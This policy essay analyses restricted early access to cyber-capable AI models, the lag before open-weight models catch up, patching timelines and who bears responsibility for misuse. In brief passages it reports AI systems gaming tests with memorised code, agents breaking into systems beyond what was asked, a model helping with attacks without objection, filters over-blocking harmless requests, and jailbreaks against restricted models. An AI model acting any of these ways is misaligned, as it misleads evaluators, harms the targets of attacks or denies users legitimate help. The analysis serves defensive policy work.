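Both American proposals leave out most of the world. The 2024 proposal covers only US companies, law and government, and Hersman would begin with close allies such as the United Kingdom. Yet a capability found in California may reappear in a model from another country within months.

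The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report divides responsibility according to each party's actual control over models and their uses, its access to information, and its ability to respond. Researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, among others, but not from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

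These criteria often point to different parties. If an academic discovers that a biological design tool can help create a pathogen, the academic has the information, the developer controls access to the tool, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. None of them can manage the danger alone, so there is a good case for a coordinator. The criteria also apply to open-weight models, but much of the responsibility would move to hosting platforms and deployers.

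The report calls for joint work on five tasks: evaluating models, verifying safety commitments, reporting and responding to incidents, governing agents and open models, and helping countries that lack expertise. Its survey of public information on 24 countries found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The researchers warn against treating the survey as a ranking. Countries may also have confidential channels the researchers could not see.

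The hardest problem is trust between rival states. If an American developer finds that its model can disable power grids, Chinese operators would benefit from an early warning, but China's military would learn from the same warning that such an attack is possible. The World Internet Conference report excludes military uses, so it does not resolve this conflict. Governments could still share defensive measures, such as a list of systems to patch, and withhold the test results behind them. Even that list would reveal something about what an attacker could do, so governments would have to decide case by case whether the warning is worth the disclosure.

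## Building defences before a capability spreads

A warning helps only those who have time to act on it. The case for giving chosen defenders a dangerous model before anyone else depends on the same condition. It has four steps:

1. A dangerous capability appears first in a few models whose developers control who uses them.
2. Other models, including open-weight ones, reach it only after a lag.
3. Defenders who have the capability early can use the lag to repair what attackers would exploit.
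4. Giving selected defenders early access therefore reduces harm.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". She argues that nobody can keep a capability out of reach for good, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, so governments should use the buffer to make society more resilient. On this view, a restriction that lasts only six months may still succeed if defenders use that time to prepare.

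### Where the capability first appears

The first step is well supported for publicly known models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable models in the institute's tests, which began in 2023, have always been closed, meaning users can reach them only through an interface the developer controls.

Mythos Preview fits the pattern if its skill was real. Some observers suspected that Anthropic's caution was partly marketing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, concluded that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, which hid the difference between them until harder tests revealed it.

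The first step is much less certain when governments build models in secret. A hostile state could train a model for attack, and its victims might learn of the capability only when the state used it, which would leave defenders no head start.

### How long the lag lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

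AISI's July estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months covers only cyber skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models from February. In longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

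The first evidence on that question came within weeks, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the lag on this test was four months.

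Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. The contractor Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multistage attacks, and it completed three. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model from December 2025, about eight months earlier.

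Z.ai's training methods may explain part of the disagreement. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so the model may be better at that than at a long attack with many stages that depend on one another. Its scores may also overstate its ability. When Irregular tested whether it could find flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Anthropic, which sells closed models, also has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones.

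A planner should probably assume a lag of about four months for writing exploits and about seven for complete attacks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and both lags are shorter than most of that range. Attackers may also pay less once the open models are available. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

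### Subtracting the time defenders need

A lag of several months is useful only if repairs take less time than that. The table follows one serious flaw from the day a developer finishes a model to the day most users are safe. The figure for writing a patch comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, where a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The figures for finding the flaw and installing the patch are assumptions.

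| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The government reviews the model before other partners receive it | 30 | The maximum under Executive Order 14409 |
| A partner finds the flaw, confirms it and tells the maintainer | 30 | Assumed |
| The maintainer writes a patch | 14 | Average reported for Project Glasswing |
| Organisations install the patch | 60 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **134** | |

With 30-day months, a lag of four to seven months is 120 to 210 days. The time left over is

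120 − 134 = −14 days, or 210 − 134 = 76 days.

At the short end of the range, attackers get the capability two weeks before most users have the patch, and at the long end they get it eleven weeks after. If partners could start work during the government's review, defenders would finish 16 days ahead of attackers at the short end and 106 days ahead at the long end. Cutting installation time by a month would have the same effect, and would also help with flaws that no AI had found.

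The calculation leaves out the other flaws that maintainers have to fix. They receive reports in bulk, and some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. One month into the programme, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them. The two-week average covers only completed repairs, so it is a poor guide to how long a flaw still in the queue will take to fix.

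Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because the changed code reveals where the flaw was. Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive the update that contains it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix is therefore safer while only trusted defenders have a capable model. This is a good reason to publish fixes early, but a stronger reason to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

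### What Project Glasswing achieved

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Besides the partners already mentioned, Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* lists Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic said it withheld the model from the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse.

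In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and all of them had to meet security requirements (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026). They came from sectors such as energy, water, healthcare and communications. By 12 June Anthropic had also released Fable 5, which Hersman describes as the safeguarded version of Mythos.

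The first agreements with partners contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the partners requested. In May, Anthropic relaxed the terms so that partners could share findings with other companies, governments and the public. The change mattered because a flaw in a shared component affects many organisations outside the programme, and Anthropic could not have passed on every warning itself.

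Anthropic says the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported 23,019 possible flaws. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real, which is good evidence that the model finds genuine flaws.

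The evidence on repairs is less encouraging. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings by 8 September, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. Of those 2,736, maintainers had fixed 202, another 2,096 were listed as disclosed to the maintainer, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that fixes had risen to 217 by 11 November.

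At the average pace of the first five months, about 40 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than four years to repair the 2,096 remaining flaws. The real pace may be faster, since Anthropic did not update the ledger from May until September and may have recorded some repairs late or not at all.

The 217 fixes also can't be the programme's whole result, because Mozilla alone fixed more than that. The ledger seems to cover Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects and to omit what partners found in their own code, which would make the two sets of figures compatible. Mozilla had the model, owned the code and employed people to repair it. The open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, received reports from outside and had to fit the repairs around their other work. Early access helped partners like Mozilla faster than it helped these maintainers, so money for maintainers might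 now prevent more harm than another round of partners.

Neither set of figures measures attacks prevented. Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public, so the 217 repairs could include most of the flaws attackers would have used, or none of them. A fair test would compare break-ins at organisations inside the programme with those at similar organisations outside it. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic chose partners partly for their good security.

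### Restricting a function, or delaying a download

OpenAI had been preparing a trusted access programme since at least December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers in September 2026, it restricted only some functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported at the time that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI plans to widen that group through Daybreak, the programme for defenders it announced in May.

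This arrangement lets a novelist or an accountant use the new model immediately. But the public version still contains the capability, so protection depends on how reliably the model refuses misuse. Members of the public can try to jailbreak Astra, which they could not do with Mythos Preview in April because they had no access to it. The model may also refuse to help honest defenders outside the group test their own networks.

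An open-weight developer can stage access only before it releases the weights. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in a controlled environment. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Glasswing took two weeks on average to patch a single flaw, so the delay gave partners time to examine the model but far too little to repair what it could attack. American policy does not fill this gap, since the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

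### Who should get early access

In every restricted release, someone must choose which defenders get access. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, argues that developers should not make this choice alone. It proposes a process called "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on coordinated disclosure, that would make the rules public but keep the technical findings private. The process would have to settle five questions, which the table applies to the two main American schemes.

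| Question | Project Glasswing | The US trusted-partner scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Builders and operators of critical systems whom Anthropic selects | Criteria unpublished |
| What must participants do? | Meet security requirements and observe the terms on sharing | Unpublished |
| How does access widen? | About 50 organisations in April, about 150 more in June | The government first, for up to 30 days, then trusted partners |
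| Who coordinates? | Anthropic | The developer and federal agencies |
| Who sets the rules? | Anthropic | Federal agencies, in a framework they have kept secret |

Four Comcast employees wrote the proposal, and Comcast, a telecommunications company, would have a good claim to early access. Their main argument doesn't depend on that interest. No single developer knows which software runs telephone exchanges, power stations and payment systems, so a developer that picks partners from its own contacts will miss whole sectors. They also warn that if only one of two rival banks has a model that finds flaws, customers may move to that bank for a reason unrelated to how well either is run.

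Letting the government choose who gets access also creates difficulties. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that by August 2026 organisations had received access to restricted models under government pressure, while the criteria for choosing them remained unpublished. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the whitelist as possibly one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute fears that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

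In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on function. An applicant would qualify because of the work it does, such as maintaining software that hospitals depend on. NIST could publish these criteria even if the tests stayed secret. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the technical thresholds in export-control rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. Published criteria would also give rejected applicants grounds for appeal.

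There is still a good reason to keep the number of partners small. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each partner has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model during the lag, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

for *n* partners. It is about 5% for 50 partners, 18% for 200 and 86% for 2,000. Each new partner should therefore be able to repair something that the existing ones can't.

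### Small organisations and other countries

The first companies to receive Mythos Preview were large technology and Wall Street firms, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. This led to the complaint that everyone else remained exposed. Most small organisations need help installing patches more than they need access to the model. A rural hospital, for example, doesn't write its own operating system. When Microsoft, which has the model, finds a flaw and releases a patch, the hospital needs someone to install it. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told Help Net Security that companies should expect vendors to issue advisories faster than their maintenance schedules could handle. Keeping up will be harder for a hospital with one part-time technician than for a bank.

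The complaint is stronger for small organisations that maintain software themselves. Five people who write the control program for a make of water pump may protect hundreds of towns, and no larger company can repair their code. A test based on function would admit them, but one based on size or reputation probably would not. The clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409 should reach some other small organisations, since the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators the clearinghouse is meant to serve.

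Other countries have less certain prospects. Even after the June expansion, Glasswing reached only a little over 15 countries, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating the terms of its access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still could not tell in October whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A country without its own developers could therefore depend for access on rules it cannot see.

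Open-weight models give excluded defenders an alternative. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He thinks attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Next Web reports both opinions, which can largely be reconciled. Hugging Face is a technology company with the skill to deploy a new model during an emergency, so its success is weak evidence about what a hospital could do with the same model.

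### Why biology is different

Patching is only one way to reduce harm, and some dangers can't be patched. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of measure societies can take once a capability has spread. Measures that avoid harm make a dangerous use less likely, for example through criminal penalties. Defensive measures make such a use less likely to succeed. Remedies limit the damage after the first harm has occurred. The paper treats restrictions on the model itself as a separate approach, because they slow the spread of a capability without preparing society for it. Glasswing combined the two approaches by restricting a model to gain time for defence.

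The table applies these categories to a cyberattack and to a deliberately released pathogen.

| Kind of measure | Cyberattack | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prosecution of hackers | Prosecution, and treaties against biological weapons |
| Defend | Patches, separated networks | Screening of DNA orders, vaccination in advance, clean indoor air |
| Remedy | Backups, restored service | Disease surveillance, treatment, new vaccines |

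Almost everything in the cyber column works faster. A maintainer can repair a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to pass trials, factories have to produce it and people have to accept it. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the first authorised vaccines arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by historical standards but still longer than any of the measured lags. Those researchers had the sequence to work from, while defenders preparing before an attack would not know which pathogen to expect.

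Screening DNA orders is the nearest biological equivalent of a software patch. Someone who wants to build a virus usually needs to buy pieces of DNA. The supplier can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If a new model learns to design harmful proteins that don't resemble known ones, its developer can warn the suppliers, who can update their screening software. There are far fewer suppliers than computers in the world, so an update can take effect quickly. But a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, and a design that resembles nothing in the database may pass the screening.

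Surveillance, such as testing sewage for unusual genetic material, works only after people are infected, but early detection is still valuable. If cases double every three days, an outbreak detected twelve days sooner is one-sixteenth the size when it is found.

The first two steps of the head-start argument are also weaker in biology. Academic groups often publish biological design tools openly, so those capabilities never pass through a guarded stage. AISI cautions that its cyber results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so they are no basis for assuming a lag of four to seven months in biology.

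Hersman adds that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, whereas biological attacks are rare, so defenders have little experience to learn from. She cites a 2025 study in which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The low completion rates in the uplift trial with novices show how large that difference can be.

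These differences affect how long a restriction should last. In cybersecurity, a developer can plan to widen access as its partners fix their vulnerabilities. In biology, defenders may never finish, so the reasons for restricting a dangerous function still apply after a few months. Defenders should first use the extra time on measures that work against many pathogens, such as better screening, surveillance and clean air, because these don't depend on predicting which pathogen an attacker will use.

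### Government-led assessment and coalition defence

Every defence described so far begins with a capability that a company has found in its own model. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments must also prepare for what hostile states and dangerous people could do with the most advanced models, including models unlike anything a private company is building. A company cannot discover such threats by testing its own product. The paper therefore calls for the US government to be formally responsible for evaluating these threats and the danger that people lose control of a highly capable model.

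One or more public institutions would lead the work. They would operate inside and outside the companies, learning from the companies' methods and protecting their intellectual property. The same people would then help design countermeasures, because those who study a threat usually know best what is needed to stop it. The essay compares this with vaccine research, which requires scientists to handle dangerous pathogens in secure laboratories. Some of the work would also use data from government networks that no company could collect itself.

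Zelikow and colleagues want a coalition to build these defences because the talent, chips, cloud computing and software behind advanced AI are spread across many allied countries. Members would have to be "ready, willing, and able", so that each contributes something. A small circle of countries would start the defensive work, and wider circles would include suppliers and eventually the rest of the international community.

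Government-led assessment is the best available answer to the weakness in the first step of the head-start argument. If intelligence agencies learn that a rival state is close to a capability, defenders can begin before any company announces it. But the proposal assumes capable public institutions. The essay describes the US AI Safety Institute as a likely hub for this work, but the institute's successor, CAISI, is small and unsettled. Technical cooperation has continued, however. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks and helped with attacks without objection. Allies can use such results to judge how far rival models still lag.

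A small coalition would also recreate the dispute over who gets early access, this time between countries. How much this matters depends on the defence. When a coalition member finds a flaw in widely used software, the patch also reaches users in non-member countries, but vaccines, screening databases and intelligence warnings reach outsiders only if the members decide to share them.

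## Arguments about who is responsible for misuse

When defences fail and misuse harms someone, people who ask who was responsible can mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four meanings in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard because that duty came with his post. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane enough to control them, and a court held him responsible for the deaths. *Hart on Responsibility*, a study of this classification, calls these role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility. Hart counted both moral blame and legal liability as liability responsibility.

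Disputes over AI misuse mostly concern causal, moral, role-based and legal responsibility. In a hypothetical case, a small firm's customer uses its chatbot, which is built on a large developer's model, to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital has to postpone operations. The customer, the firm, the developer and the hospital technician who left a server unpatched are all causally responsible, because each contributed to the break-in. Moral responsibility is narrower, because people deserve blame only if they had some control over what they did and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. These duties exist before anything goes wrong, so the technician had a duty to patch the server even if nobody attacked it. Legal responsibility is whatever the law will enforce. Blameless people can bear it, as when an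 employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

Peter Cane, a legal scholar, argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that the role responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical and mental capacity. He writes about government, but his argument also applies to companies. The developer of a closed model has the power to cut off a dangerous user, so it makes sense for it to have a duty to do so. A developer that has published the model's weights no longer has that power over people who run their own copies, even if its staff are highly skilled.

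### The problem of many hands

In the hospital case, the developer can point out that its terms forbid hacking. The firm can say that it relied on the developer's safeguards, and the technician can say that nobody gave him time to install the patch. All three excuses may be partly true, but together they leave the hospital with nobody to hold to account except the attacker, whom the police may never find.

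*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thinks both distort what responsibility means. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) explains that if only the organisation is responsible, then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

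He would ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted under compulsion or in ignorance. This is easier when the outcome is described narrowly. Perhaps no single person caused the environmental harm from an oil spill, but an investigator can probably find out who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, nobody is responsible for "AI-enabled crime" as a whole, but someone at the small firm decided to accept customers without checking them.

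Thompson concedes that the damage may exceed what individuals can fairly be blamed for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing "in principle". In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for deliberate misuse is nearly always fragmented, since at least one person meant to do harm. A case where an AI agent breaks into a network unasked is closer to a void, because every human involved may have wanted something harmless.

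Thompson's officials worked for one government, where somebody could reorganise their duties. In cases of AI misuse, the developer, the firm and the hospital have no common superior, so assigning a duty to any of them requires an argument. There are four main arguments.

### The misuser

The argument that the misuser alone is responsible goes as follows:

1. A person who freely chooses to harm others is responsible for the harm.
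2. If such a choice comes between someone's earlier conduct and the harm, the earlier party is not responsible for the harm.
3. In a case of misuse, the user makes that choice after the developer and the deployer have done their work.
4. The misuser is therefore responsible, and the developer and deployer are not.

The second premise has a long history. The Cato Institute's *Products Liability* illustrates the traditional American view of liability with a bottle of Coke. A customer could recover damages if the bottle exploded while he was opening it, but not if a third party had made it dangerous by shaking it.

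A reader commenting on *Principles for product liability with application to AI* gives an economic version of this argument. A manufacturer can redesign a product once to guard against user error, which saves every user from having to be constantly careful. Guarding against malice is much harder, because a malicious user can study the new design and find a way round it. But that user can very easily avoid the harm by not being malicious. The commenter concludes that someone who tells an AI to write a fake report should be liable for it.

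The second premise is flawed because one person's guilt does not by itself absolve others. If a pharmacist leaves the morphine cabinet open overnight and a burglar empties it, the burglar chose to steal, but the pharmacist shares responsibility because guarding against burglars was part of the job. The economic version has a similar weakness. The malicious user could easily refrain, but he is the person who won't, so a society that relies on his restraint has no protection.

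A defender of the argument can reply that responsibility has to stop somewhere. If everyone who made a crime possible were responsible for it, the electricity company and whoever wrote the hospital's network manual would be too. This is a good reason to hold earlier parties responsible only for specific dangers that they had reason to expect and the means to reduce, but it does not show that the misuser alone is responsible. The misuser deserves most of the moral blame, usually far more than anyone else, but that does not settle who should have made the attack harder.

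### The developer

The case against the developer does not depend on bad intentions:

1. Anyone who creates a serious and foreseeable danger must take reasonable steps to reduce it.
2. A developer that trains a model with a dangerous capability creates such a danger.
3. The developer is best placed to reduce it, because one change to the model can affect every user.
4. The developer is therefore responsible for harm that reasonable steps would have prevented.

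Misuse can be foreseeable even if a developer cannot know which customer will attack which hospital. Thompson similarly argues that managers need not predict a particular subordinate's mistake, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. A company that has tested its model on simulated network attacks can hardly claim to be surprised when somebody uses it for a real one.

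Developers cannot foresee every misuse. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), gives the example of two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI's testers had concentrated on malware and misleading political content, but users also produced spam for a dubious medical product and role-played racist fantasies, which the company had not expected. The second premise is therefore strong for the dangers that developers now test for routinely, but weaker for uses that nobody had thought of.

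The most difficult objection is that attackers will use a competitor's model instead. If a competitor will release an equally capable model within months, the first developer may feel that its restraint changes very little. But the competitor can make the same claim about the first developer, and if the excuse works for both, neither is responsible for a danger they created together. Competitors also rarely catch up immediately, and a delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. The objection does reduce a late developer's responsibility, because releasing the tenth model with a given skill adds much less danger than releasing the first.

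The third premise also needs to be qualified. A request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network is legitimate from the hospital's own staff but criminal from a stranger, even though the words may be identical. Boulanin and colleagues report that output filters often block harmless requests because they react too strongly to certain words. A developer that sees only the words has to choose between refusing honest users and helping some dishonest ones, while someone who knows the customer is better able to tell them apart.

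### The deployer

The deployer is usually the party that can most easily distinguish harmful from legitimate use, because it knows the users' setting and can see who opened the account, how they pay and what they normally ask for. The argument for holding it responsible is that whoever can most easily make this distinction should make it, and that the deployer chose to offer these users the product. On this view, the deployer is responsible for misuse that a reasonable check would have revealed. In the hospital case, the firm could have asked the man to prove that he was authorised to test the network.

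Boulanin and colleagues list measures that companies already use, including asking users for identification, admitting only certified users, limiting the number or size of requests, watching for suspicious patterns and withdrawing licences from people who break the rules. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed methods to detect when a customer has armed one, or when one is near gunfire. The companies told SIPRI that such measures had let them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. This evidence is self-reported, and the companies also admitted that they could not foresee every way round the measures.

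*The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* (Segal, 2026) gives the main reason to resist this argument. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system has no meaningful control over how it works, even though the person closest to an injury often looks like the one who could most easily have prevented it. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across the whole system, judged by signs such as control over training data, model design and monitoring. Most of these signs point to the developer.

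His examples are medical AI, self-driving vehicles and automated credit decisions, where the danger comes largely from the system. Deliberate misuse is different because much of the danger comes from the user, and the deployer can see the user while the developer often can't. The deployer should be responsible for which users it admits and what it notices, and the developer for flaws inside the model. This division works only if the developer shares what it knows, because a deployer that doesn't know its chatbot can write working exploits has no reason to look for customers who want them.

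### The state

The argument for the state begins with the kind of good that defence is:

1. Defence against mass harm is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone, including people who have not paid for it.
2. Private parties spend too little on such goods, because most of the benefit goes to others.
3. Only the state can make everyone contribute, through taxes or binding rules.
4. The state is therefore responsible for making sure that the defence exists.

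Boulanin and colleagues describe safety in AI development as a collective action problem in which everyone gains in the long run if all companies are careful, but each company has a strong incentive to release its product first. They conclude that self-regulation will not be enough and that governments need to coordinate minimum standards.

*Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that tort law works by making wrongdoers repair the damage they cause, so it is incomplete where damage is irreparable, and the state has to regulate the risk directly. Payment cannot repair a death. After an engineered epidemic, compensation would come too late for those who most needed protection, and no developer could afford it anyway.

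Taxpayers may object that making the state responsible for defence against misuse lets companies keep the profits from dangerous models while the public pays for the defence. But the state can ensure that a defence exists without paying for all of it. It can charge developers for disease surveillance or order them to add safeguards, though the objection holds if it does neither.

States also differ greatly in capacity and authority. Boulanin and colleagues find that many lack the staff and infrastructure to assess AI risks at all. If role responsibility depends on authority and power, as Cane argues, then a government with jurisdiction over a major developer has duties that other governments cannot perform. A country with no developers can vaccinate its people and patch its hospitals' software, but it cannot order a foreign company to fix its model. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that an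 international organisation such as the International Telecommunication Union could help such countries by pooling expertise and testing facilities.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The arguments for the developer and the deployer both rely on who can reduce the danger most easily, which depends partly on cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated it as axiomatic that accident law should reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them, according to a passage quoted in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*. This principle led to the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, which *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) defines as the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. A related test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) identifies the party best suited to compare the two costs.

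Suppose that misuse of a model will cause an expected loss of $10 million if nobody does anything. Developer safeguards cost $2 million and cut the loss by 60%. Deployer checks cost $1 million and cut it by 40%. Defenders can patch the systems under attack for $4 million, which cuts it by 70%. The effects multiply, so each measure removes its percentage of whatever loss the others leave. With the developer and deployer both acting, for example, the remaining loss is

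$10 million × 0.4 × 0.6 = $2.4 million.

Adding the $3 million that they spend gives a total of $5.4 million. The table gives every combination, in millions of dollars.

| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Deployer checks | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Developer safeguards | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Patching | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Developer safeguards and deployer checks | 3 | 2.4 | **5.4** |
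| Deployer checks and patching | 5 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Developer safeguards and patching | 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| All three | 7 | 0.72 | 7.72 |

Although the phrase "cheapest cost avoider" suggests a single party, society does better here when both the developer and the deployer act than when only one does. The deployer's measure is the cheapest and prevents the most loss per dollar, but if only one party could act, the developer would be the best choice, with a total cost of $6 million. Adding patching to both measures would cost $4 million and prevent a further $1.68 million of loss, so it isn't worthwhile. If the expected loss were above about $24 million, however, all three measures together would give the lowest total cost.

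The parties may not choose the best combination even if they know what it is. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when two parties can each prevent an accident and do not know each other's costs, both may take too little care. Each party's precautions also reduce the other's expected liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other. They call this a "tragedy of common safety".

A version of the problem appears in the example even when both parties know all the numbers. Suppose the developer and deployer agree to split any loss equally. If both act, the developer pays $2 million for safeguards and $1.2 million for its half of the loss, or $3.2 million in all. If it drops its safeguards while the deployer keeps checking, it pays only half of a $6 million loss, or $3 million. With the developer's safeguards in place, the deployer pays $2.2 million if it checks and $2 million if it doesn't.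 Each saves $200,000 by leaving the work to the other, so the best outcome, in which both act, is unstable.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa recommend fines for breaking a rule of conduct, whether or not an accident follows. In the example, a fine of slightly more than $200,000 for omitting the required measure would be enough to make both parties act. But they describe an ideal regulator and set aside the possibility that companies might capture a real one. The regulator would also need good estimates of costs and effects, which nobody has for AI misuse. Even the uplift trial with novices could not establish whether the models helped.

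The calculation leaves out the misuser, because the table compares measures that somebody might take. The total does not show who should pay. *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* notes that the distribution of risk also matters, partly for reasons of justice. A solution can have the lowest total and still be unfair to one town if all the remaining loss falls on its residents.

### When the weights are open

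Suppose the developer publishes the model's weights, and attackers run their own copies without safeguards or a deployer's checks. The first two measures then achieve nothing. Without patching, the loss is $10 million. Patching alone costs $4 million and leaves a loss of $3 million, so it is the best option at a total of $7 million.

The total cost has risen by $1.6 million, but the part borne by defenders and victims has risen by $4.6 million. With the closed model, the developer and deployer spent $3 million on precautions and victims lost $2.4 million. With the open model, the developer and deployer spend nothing, and defenders and victims bear $7 million between them. The defenders are now the cheapest cost avoider only because the developer's decision removed the cheaper options.

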